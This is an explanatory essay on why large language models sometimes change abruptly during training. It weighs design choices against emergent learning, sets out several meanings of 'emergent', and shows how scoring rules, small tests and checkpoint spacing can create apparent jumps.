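# Engineered and Emergent Causes of Sudden Changes in the Training of Large Models

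## How large models are trained and where sudden changes appear

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it mainly by having it predict text and adjusting the numbers slightly after each attempt. Most measures of the model improve gradually over weeks of training, but occasionally the prediction error drops within a small fraction of the run, or the model gains a new ability within a few thousand steps. Researchers often call such an event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice, and usually mean only that the change is large and quick.

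Some sudden changes result from something the developers did, such as altering a setting partway through training. Others result from how networks learn as data, training time and model size increase, and come at moments nobody chose. Many require both causes. The difference matters in practice. If an ability can appear after a little more training, tests of an intermediate version offer limited assurance about the finished one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

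### What a training run adjusts

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, start at random values. The model takes a string of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Training a language model reduces its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model receives the words "I really like", and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.61. Averaging the loss over every token in a batch of text gives one point on the loss curve. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, cautions that this average combines many things the model may be learning,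 so the curve can fall smoothly while a single ability improves suddenly.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. After each batch, the training program works out how the loss would change if a given weight rose slightly (the gradient, g) and moves that weight a small distance the other way. In the simplest version, the update for a weight w is

w ← w − η(g + λw)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. A high rate moves the weights quickly but leaves them fluctuating around a good setting, while a low rate lets them settle. The λw term is weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. The optimiser is the exact update rule, and common optimisers also rescale g according to its recent history.

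Developers usually schedule the learning rate in advance. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such schedule for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the rate rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. This first stage of training uses 5.93 trillion tokens at about 4 million per step, which takes about 1.4 million steps.

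Nearly all large language models are transformers, which stack many layers, each with multiple attention heads. A head lets the model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Developers decide how many heads there are and how far back they can reach. In three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, for example, heads are limited to a window of 4,096 tokens. But developers do not decide what any head looks for. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their survey explains that heads start out interchangeable and take on distinct jobs during training, sometimes over a short interval.

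A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. A seed is the number that fixes the random elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a researcher who studies a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise.

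### The usual stages

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and settings. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute released its data, its code and all its intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence of stages for an open model from another laboratory.

Pretraining uses by far the most data, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. Developers set the mixture of sources, the architecture, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the context window, which is the number of tokens the model can take in at once (8,192 here). The model learns the rest through gradient descent, including grammar and facts such as the capital of France, which are not written into the code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's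 chief scientist, similarly describes the field's many techniques as mostly harnessing what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, rather than designing something from scratch.

Mid-training keeps the task of predicting the next token but uses a much smaller, selected dataset. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens with a heavy share of mathematics, code and question answering, along with some instructions and worked reasoning. Developers choose the emphasis, but they have to test the model to find out what it learns from the data and what else changes as a result. Olmo 3's developers carried out two such runs in parallel for the 32-billion-parameter model and merged the results. Merging changes the weights in a single step, without gradient descent, so it is another point where a measured quantity could jump.

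Context extension lengthens the model's context window, to about 65,000 tokens in Olmo 3. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers typically change how the model encodes the position of each token, lengthen the window in two steps, and make long documents 25 to 30 per cent of the data. The model still has to learn how to use a fact that appeared 40,000 tokens earlier. Mid-training can also develop this ability. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a mid-training run with a window of 256,000 tokens. On a test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, that run alone brought a model within about five points of one that had gone through the dedicated long-context stage, but at 256,000 tokens it trailed by 14 points.

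These three stages produce the base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good answers. Developers select or write the examples and rely on the model to generalise to other prompts. The loss is the same as before, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the answer. The choice of which tokens to count can matter a good deal. In the mid-training experiments of *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, also training on the output of software tools lowered the score on a coding benchmark by about 10 points. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE add preference tuning at this point, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

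Reinforcement learning, the last stage, replaces the examples with a score. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers choose the prompts, the grading rule (the reward) and the algorithm. They do not specify how the model should reach a high score, so it can learn behavior that nobody wrote an example of.

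Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. This is roughly right, but the division is not clean, because Olmo 3's mid-training data already includes worked reasoning. The whole sequence is also not always a single unbroken run. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel and evaluated the results before choosing a checkpoint. Part of the difference between one published checkpoint and the next may therefore come from selecting among several candidates.

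### Planned stages and observed phases

Researchers use the word "phase" both for stages that developers plan and for patterns found afterwards. Ettinger and colleagues use "initial pretraining phase" for a planned stage of training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) use the word for a pattern in their measurements. They compared the predictions of models that differed only in seed, checkpoint by checkpoint, and found four phases that no developer had scheduled: the models begin with near-uniform guesses, converge sharply, diverge sharply, and then slowly reconverge, though the smaller models never reach the last phase.

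*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, also uses "training phases" in the observed sense. It uses a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states based on measurements of their weights. Transitions between states mostly occur at about the same step regardless of the seed, but two runs of the 410-million-parameter model took a different path. The agreement across seeds suggests that the timing is due to the training set-up rather than chance, but it does not identify which part of the set-up is responsible.

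In this report, a training stage is a part of training that the developers planned as a unit. A phase change, or sudden change, is a large shift observed in a measured quantity. The two may coincide, as when loss drops on the first day of mid-training, but a phase change can also occur in the middle of a stage, and a new stage can begin without a phase change.

### Three places where jumps appear

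The most direct way to see a sudden change is to compare checkpoints from one training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tests subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the model's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to above 90 per cent. The study's last checkpoint came at 286 billion tokens, so the rise took less than 2 per cent of the run. OLMo-1B, another model of the same size, improved in a more staggered way.

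Jumps also appear between models of different sizes. When researchers plot an ability against the number of parameters, it may be near zero up to some size and substantial just beyond it. Each point on such a plot is a separate training run, and the runs rarely differ only in size. For example, the two Olmo 3 models come from one team and one recipe, but the larger had twice the peak learning rate, batch size, and amount of context-extension data, and its pretraining schedule stopped early at 5.5 trillion tokens.

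Comparisons between models released at different dates are even less controlled. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss figures OpenAI published for its base models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so better reinforcement learning on those same models cannot be the direct cause. Changes in data, architecture, size and computation remain possible causes.

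Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) faces a similar difficulty with test scores. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer show a one-off jump on three of four measures, but heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer were introduced over the same few months. Outsiders can seldom separate the effects of such simultaneous changes, because they lack the training recipes. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 27 releases of models with downloadable weights. Of these, 23 disclosed how much data went into pretraining, but none met the study's criteria for disclosing the mix of subject areas or giving access to the training code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) had to train their own small models, combining every year's public recipe with every year's public data, to separate the effects of recipe and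 data.

Experiments within a single run are much cleaner than comparisons across sizes or releases. A run's checkpoints share their architecture, starting weights and data order, so any change between two of them came from the training steps in between. There are still several possible causes, since the learning rate, the amount of training and sometimes the data all change together. To separate them, a researcher can return to the checkpoint just before the change and continue training from it twice, altering one factor in one of the continuations. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. It also costs less, because it repeats only the training around the change, while a comparison across sizes or releases needs a complete run for every point. Ettinger and colleagues put the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at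 rental prices. Testing a change with fresh seeds, however, still requires training from the beginning.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the method can locate a change. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but its first two Olmo 3 checkpoints are from steps 0 and 1,000. Olmo 3 trains on 4 million tokens per step, so an improvement in grammar like Pythia-1B's could begin and end between those two checkpoints.

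### A curve with two drops

Suppose a developer trains a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for 100,000 steps on a fixed mixture of data. The figures below are invented. The loss starts at 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000, which is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

| Step | Learning rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start of warm-up | 10.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3.60 |
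| 30,000 | 0.0003 | 3.31 |
| 31,000 | 0.0003 | 3.12 |
| 80,000 | 0.0003, then cut to 0.00003 | 2.90 |
| 81,000 | 0.00003 | 2.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 2.72 |

The curve has two drops, each about a thousand steps long. The first begins at step 30,000, when the schedule makes no change. The second begins at step 80,000, exactly when the schedule cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value.

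Timing alone does not show that the developer caused the later drop, at step 80,000, or that the learning process caused the earlier one, at step 30,000. The model might have been about to improve at step 80,000 anyway. The earlier drop could have come from an unusual run of documents in the shuffled data or from the end of a fault in the code. The model may instead have acquired a new skill at step 30,000, but the timing of that would depend partly on the weight decay the developer chose before the run began.

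## What "engineered" and "emergent" mean

Researchers use "emergent" in at least six senses and "engineered" in at least three, and the same drop in loss can be emergent in one sense and not in another. In the invented run above, the loss falls at step 30,000, when the schedule makes no change, and again at step 80,000, when the schedule cuts the learning rate. Whether the first drop is emergent and the second engineered depends on which senses we use. Some arguments about whether an ability "really" emerged are also arguments about which sense to use.

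### Absent in smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known definition of "emergent" for language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic.

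An ability that is absent in small models may still be predictable. If every small model scores at chance, those scores can't be used to predict when performance will rise, but another measurement might help. Wei and colleagues also warn that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, because a model trained on better data may acquire it at a smaller size. Design choices therefore partly determine when an ability appears, even when it meets this definition of emergent.

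Nor does the definition exclude abilities that developers were aiming for. Wei and colleagues list instruction following, which developers had deliberately trained by fine-tuning models on tasks phrased as instructions. The fine-tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. (Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models with a different architecture.)

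The definition compares separately trained models, so strictly it does not apply to a change within one run. Anyone who calls the drop at step 30,000 emergent is either using another sense of the word or treating training time as a kind of scale.

### New organisation at a higher level

Wei and colleagues trace their idea to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and does so a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Unlike ammonia, it keeps its orientation permanently, and chemists need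 to know that orientation to describe how sugar behaves.

Nothing in that series is abrupt. Anderson does discuss phase transitions, but they become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, turn this idea into a test for language models. A physicist can describe a liquid by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, or can use fluid dynamics, which predicts what the liquid will do from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Krakauer and colleagues reserve "emergence" for cases in which a compact higher-level description like this replaces the details, and they say that the change need not be sudden. To show emergence in a neural network, a researcher would have to find a few internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to the individual weights,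 and a high test score would not be enough.

One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. This would be emergence without any comparison of model sizes. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven, because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the model relied on the representation was weak.

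They also give an opposite example, in which performance jumps but nothing has emerged in their sense. A computer program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly. A network might likewise learn a skill in pieces and show no gain until the last piece is in place.

However, their test is hard to apply. They point out that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because someone designed or trained them to produce the behaviour in question. Quartz, by contrast, has electrical properties that nobody designed, trained or selected. A language model is hard to place between the two, because training adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous body of human text. The more of an ability the text already contains, the weaker the case for calling that ability emergent, and for most models outsiders don't know what was in the text or what happened inside the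 network.

### Derivable only by running the process

Philosophers have a more formal notion of emergence. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts, a rule for how the parts change, and a large-scale state of the system. The state is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule over and over.

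His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow one rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A five-cell pattern called the glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so anyone can calculate where it will be after a million steps without running them. The R pentomino, which also starts with five cells, throws out debris and gliders irregularly. Bedau writes that the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to let the game run.

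In training, D is the update rule, and the external conditions are the starting weights and the order of the data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that neural networks are emergent in much this way, because people build them on purpose but cannot derive their abilities from the behaviour of single neurons. It cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth had as much effect as redrawing all the weights at random.

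That makes a shortcut for predicting the exact final weights unlikely, but large-scale events may still be predictable. Biderman and colleagues note that developers already forecast a run's final loss from the model's size and the available computation. The runs in *PolyPythias* also mostly changed state at about the same step, regardless of seed.

A bigger problem here is that Bedau's notion covers too much. He believes weak emergence is rampant in all complex systems. The drop at step 80,000 probably qualifies too, because the developer knows when the learning rate will fall but may have to run the training to learn that the loss will reach 2.76. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a further objection from some critics, that a need for simulation is a fact about human knowledge and not about the world. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, answers that the complexity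 is in the network of causes itself, whether or not anyone is trying to explain it. If he is right, it is also hard to establish that a given drop is weakly emergent, since someone may still find a shortcut.

### Abrupt, or unintended

Later writers often make suddenness part of the definition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) says that emergent abilities appear abruptly once scaling reaches a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar wording but adds that some of the jumps may come from the choice of metric. The blog Windows on Theory illustrates how this can happen with an athlete whose jumping height improves smoothly with practice, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

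Others use "emergent" for any ability the model was not trained to have. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of GPT-3 multiplying two-digit numbers without explicit training. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, find two different claims in this usage. The first is that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability. They knew of no evidence that this was true of any ability, and no method for checking it. The second is that the data contained something relevant but the developers were unaware of it. In that case, they remark, training a model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. They are not surprised that a chatbot can produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, because people have posted so many chess games online.

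They also found researchers using "emergent" for abilities that a model does learn from its pretraining data, which is close to the opposite meaning.

Applied to the invented run, the senses give different verdicts:

| Sense of "emergent" | Drop at step 30,000 | Drop at step 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models | Unknown until someone trains smaller models | Probably not, since cutting the rate should help them too |
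| New organisation, or a compact higher-level description | Possible, but someone has to look inside the model | Doubtful, since the weights may only be settling |
| Derivable only by running the process | Perhaps both its timing and its size | Perhaps its size, but not the date of the cut |
| Abrupt | Yes | Yes |
| Unintended | Yes | No |

### Three senses of "engineered"

In the loosest sense, a behaviour is engineered if something in the code or the data contributes to it. Weight decay operates at every step of the invented run, so every change in that run is engineered in this sense. The illegal chess moves are too, because the web pages in the training data contributed to them, even though nobody collected those pages for that purpose.

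In another sense, a behaviour is engineered if developers intended it as an outcome. They may not get the outcome they intend, as when the instruction data meant to improve small models made them worse.

The most useful sense is causal. A developer's choice is a cause of a sudden change if altering that choice alone makes the change disappear, happen at a different time, or become larger or smaller. An experiment can settle this regardless of what the developer intended.

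The result depends on what the experiment holds fixed. Biderman and colleagues describe this problem for data attribution, which tries to find the training examples that produced a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. Others keep the actual order and estimate how each example affected this particular model. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so an example may strongly affect one model but have very little effect on average.

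From here on, an engineered cause of a sudden change is a specific design choice that, if altered while everything else stays the same, removes, moves or resizes the change. Design choices include mistakes. An emergent change arises from the learning process or from scale, and no design choice specifies or schedules it. Where we use either term in another sense, we name that sense.

The two terms can apply to the same event. If the drop at step 30,000 moves to step 45,000 when the developer halves the weight decay, the drop is still emergent, because no line of the code specifies it, but weight decay is an engineered cause of its timing.

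### Deliberate causes and intended effects

Intention alone cannot separate engineered causes from emergent ones, as a table of four invented cases shows. The table sorts the cases by whether the developers introduced the cause deliberately and whether they intended the effect.

| | Effect intended | Effect not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause introduced deliberately** | A scheduled learning-rate drop lowers the loss | A filtered dataset delays an ability |
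| **Cause not introduced deliberately** | None of the four cases | A coding error lengthens answers; an ability appears that nobody aimed at |

The learning-rate drop is the easy case. The developer schedules it in order to lower the loss, and the loss falls as expected.

In the filtering case, suppose developers delete pages full of digits because most of them are spam, and arithmetic then appears at step 60,000 instead of step 40,000. The filter is an engineered cause of the delay because the developers chose it deliberately, even though they did not expect the delay. The filter does not explain why the model can learn arithmetic at all, or why the ability develops within a thousand steps once it starts to appear.

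Suppose a coding error in the grading program gives extra credit for every additional line, and the model's answers suddenly double in length during reinforcement learning. Nobody wanted the error or the long answers, but the error is still an engineered cause, because the answers would be shorter if the run were repeated with the error corrected.

The table puts an ability that nobody aimed at in the same cell as the coding error, although the two need very different explanations. No single line of code stands out as one that could be corrected to remove the ability. The ability's place in the table is also debatable. If its cause is the model's larger scale, then the developers introduced that cause deliberately, and the ability belongs beside the filtered dataset.

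The remaining cell would hold lucky accidents. For example, developers might include a set of mathematics problems twice by mistake and get the improvement in mathematics they had wanted.

### The argument that the distinction is empty

A sceptic can argue that none of this sorting is worth doing:

1. Every learned behaviour depends on design choices.
2. Every design choice affects behaviour only through learning.
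3. A purely engineered change would owe nothing to learning, and a purely emergent change would owe nothing to design.
4. So no change is purely engineered or purely emergent.
5. So the distinction is empty.

Learned behaviour depends on design, because there is no model without data, an architecture and an objective. Havlík, who defends emergence in neural networks, grants that these networks are the product of deliberate effort.

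Design almost always works through learning. Writing a lower learning rate into a file doesn't change a model's predictions until gradient descent uses it. Merging two checkpoints is an exception, but the result still depends on what the two models had already learned. The sceptic can therefore conclude that most sudden changes are neither purely engineered nor purely emergent.

The last step is the weak one, because it assumes that the distinction is useful only if some changes are purely engineered or purely emergent. Every house fire needs both oxygen and a source of heat, but it is still true and useful to report that a faulty heater caused one. The oxygen is not equally to blame, because the house next door also had oxygen and did not burn.

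Another objection to the conclusion draws on *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), according to which causality connects events at the same scale, while emergence connects descriptions at different scales. If so, "engineered" and "emergent" can both apply to the same change. A developer's filter can delay an ability, and that ability can still consist of many small weight changes that a compact description summarises. But this objection uses "emergent" in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, and it doesn't help explain why a drop came at step 30,000.

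### Why now, and why in this run?

The investigator's answer works because it compares two houses. Philosophers call this contrastive explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports that most writers in the area hold that every why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when Q is unstated. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that a good answer to such a question cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where P did not happen. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls this rule the Difference Condition.

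Suppose the developer forks the invented run at step 79,000 and keeps the cut in the learning rate in only one continuation. The loss drops at step 80,000 only in that continuation. Both continuations have the same architecture, data and starting weights, so these can't explain the difference, but the cut can. The sceptic was right that the drop also depends on everything else in the run, but everything else is the same in both continuations, so it can't explain why the loss drops in only one.

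*Contrastive Explanation* also covers contrasts between times, such as why the loss dropped at step 30,000 and not at step 20,000. The settings were the same at both steps. If the batches of text were also ordinary, the explanation must lie in what the model learned between the two steps.

Sometimes the cause is chance, rather than design or a regular feature of learning. Two runs may differ only in their seed, and one may gain an ability that the other lacks. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, near the thresholds where abilities appear, chance variation between runs leads to distinct groups of models that generalise differently. Chance then explains why one run gained the ability and the other did not, but it could have this effect only because the set-up put both runs near a threshold.

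So the contrastive reply defeats the argument that the distinction is empty. The strongest objection to it is that its answer depends on the comparison. If we compare step 30,000 with step 20,000, the explanation is what the model had learned, but if we compare the run with another that had half the weight decay and dropped at step 45,000, the explanation is a design choice. A developer who wanted credit for an ability, or to avoid blame for one, could pick whichever comparison suited them.

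I think this objection is correct, but the problem it raises is limited. It means that the question "Was this change engineered or emergent?" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. Then the answer is a matter of fact, and choosing a different alternative does not make the first answer false.

Two difficulties remain. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports Lipton's view that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than a request for a complete explanation, because they leave so much out. The filter explains why arithmetic came late, but not how the model does arithmetic. A single comparison can also mislead when two causes each matter only in the presence of the other, which makes experiments harder to design.

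### Explaining a model by its history

Comparing a model at different times requires a record of its training. For a long time, most research on the inner workings of models looked only at the finished model. *Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023) compares this to biology before Darwin. Europeans once thought that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was being a generous host, which seemed plausible without the idea that cuckoos had evolved to exploit other birds.

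Saphra argues against assuming that every tidy structure inside a model exists because it serves a purpose. Some structures may be like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Others may be side effects, or may have mattered only as prerequisites for later structures. A structure could plausibly outlast its function because models behave very differently early in training, when they mostly track which words tend to follow which.

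Selective neurons, which respond to one category of input such as pictures of dogs, are a good example. Researchers hoped these neurons would show how a network recognises things. Biderman and colleagues recount that the neurons turned out to harm performance, and that later work found this was because they were remnants of early training. Someone who saw only the finished network might have wrongly concluded that the objective called for such neurons, or that they had emerged because they were useful.

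Saphra nearly made a similar mistake. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the trained models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The obvious explanation was that runs got trapped in separate basins, regions of low loss that gradient descent does not easily leave, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. The team checked earlier checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

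The best objection to Saphra is that a structure's purpose depends on what it does now, which a researcher can test by removing it from the finished model and seeing what breaks, without knowing its history. In the case of the selective neurons, researchers discovered the harm before they knew the history. Saphra concedes much of this, writing that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims don't require observing training. But she replies that interventions have their own faults, because removing a part puts the model into a state it was never in during training, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the part's usual job. That seems to me a good reason to use both methods, but a weaker reason to think that history comes first.

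Trott goes further and holds that understanding a model includes understanding its causal history. He follows Biderman and colleagues, who want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as why it gave a certain output. Trott doubts that any one procedure will settle questions about language models. He wants researchers to build a "justificatory web", in which different kinds of evidence support one another, and he thinks the history of training belongs in it.

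His own work with a collaborator shows what studying training history can add. They studied how models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to improve at this fairly sharply around step 1,000. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, some attention heads began to draw on the helpful word ("marinated") at the same time. Trott points out that this timing does not show that the heads caused the improvement, so the pair disabled them at each checkpoint. Performance fell, except at the earliest checkpoints, where the model did not yet have the ability. The effect was weaker in larger models, apparently because several heads had overlapping functions.

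Barez and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a mechanism formed and using its formation to learn about the finished model. Trott's experiment does the second well. It gives good evidence that the heads contribute to the ability, but it does not explain why they formed around step 1,000 rather than step 5,000.

The most serious objection to the historical view is that a record of one run does not show what would have happened with other data or a different learning rate, which is what defines an engineered cause. Combining evidence from many studies does not remove the difficulty if the models are all similar, since the studies may agree because the models share the same design choices. Trott admits that he has examined a simple behaviour in only a handful of models. Some historical findings have been tested on a wider range of models. Early in training, language models' predictions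 come to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences, and Trott reports that researchers have seen this order in models of many sizes trained on different collections of text. One developer's settings are therefore unlikely to explain the order, though they could still determine when each step happens.

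## Whether a sudden change is real or produced by the measurement

Asking why a sudden change happened at a particular step assumes that the change was real. A curve can jump even when the model has been improving steadily, because of how researchers scored its answers, spaced their checkpoints or drew the graph. Abrupt learning can also occur while the curve stays smooth.

### All-or-nothing scoring

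Researchers often give a model credit only for a completely correct answer. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this scoring method explains why many abilities, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, seem to appear suddenly in large models.

Their argument starts from something smooth. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

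loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of the correct token, p = exp(−loss), then rises smoothly too. If an answer has K tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^K. The expected number of wrong tokens is K(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of 50 tokens, the two measures look like this:

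| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 2.0 | 13.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

Each row has 1.5 fewer mistakes than the one before, yet most of the gain in fully correct answers comes in the last row. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. If mistakes tend to occur together, the true curve is less steep than this one.

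They tested the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same answers with two metrics. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. Token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Of the claimed emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand, over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the model's top choice. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules, because the most widely used rules would tend to show the most jumps anyway. In a more direct test on LaMDA, a family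 of Google models, Schaeffer's team replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each option, and the jumps disappeared.

Researchers have also produced jumps on purpose through their choice of measurement. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improve smoothly as they grow, but the number of photographs they reconstruct to within a fixed error can rise abruptly.

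These results show that a scoring rule can produce a jump and did so in several well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean every jump arises this way. The GPT-3 evidence is also thin. It has only four data points, with no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it can't establish or rule out a jump within that 26-fold gap.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" in these plots. It also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench as a whole. They divided the full range of a model family's results by the typical change from one size to the next, and looked for values above 100. The survey rightly calls this threshold stringent, because if results usually move by one percentage point between neighbouring sizes, even a leap from 0 to 100 per cent would not exceed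 it.

The jump in fully correct answers may still matter a great deal to users. A computer program with one wrong token often fails to run, so models become useful over a short range of sizes if their share of fully correct answers rises from 0.5 to 60 per cent. But given the calculation, the jump is not evidence that something inside the network changed just as quickly.

### Small tests, stretched axes and missing checkpoints

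A model that gets 0.5 per cent of answers right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 60 per cent of the time. On 1,000 questions, that happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Small tests therefore make weak models look incapable, and the ability seems to appear suddenly when the first correct answers show up. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, even when scored by exact match.

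Noise in small tests also produces sudden jumps. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and are each tested on a separate sample of 100 questions. Their scores will differ by 10 points or more roughly one time in six. Anyone who looks through enough curves will therefore find some that jump. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which gives nearly 90,000 possible combinations.

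The scale of the horizontal axis can also distort how sudden a change looks. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steps 1,000 to 10,000 take up as much width as steps 10,000 to 100,000. If a score rises in a straight line from 0 to 50 per cent over 100,000 steps, a logarithmic axis starting at step 1 shows it at or below 5 per cent for the first four fifths of the width, then climbing steeply in the last fifth. The same axis can make a fast change early in training look gradual, because it spreads steps 100 to 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the run, over a fifth of the width.

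The start of almost any run looks like a sudden drop in loss when training time is plotted on a linear axis, which seems the natural choice if "sudden" means "within a small part of training". In the invented run, the first tenth of training accounts for 89 per cent of the total fall in loss. A claim about an early jump therefore needs a comparison with how fast everything else was changing at the time.

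The spacing of checkpoints can also affect how sudden a change looks. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the internal state of Pythia-1.4B with two numbers for each document and layer: how distinct the document's tokens are from those of other documents, and how many directions they vary in. Trained models occupy one region of the map these numbers form. Between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, the share of Pythia's later-layer states in that region rose from almost none to the great majority.

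Those 256 steps are about 0.2 per cent of the run, so the change was quick. It is impossible to tell whether it took ten steps or all 256, because Pythia's developers released no checkpoint in between. Counting the states inside a boundary is also a kind of all-or-nothing scoring, so the count can jump if steadily drifting states all cross the boundary at about the same time. However, Song and colleagues also measured how far each layer continues the movement of the layer before. This measure uses no boundary, and it dropped in the same interval. The boundary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the evidence comes from one run of one model.

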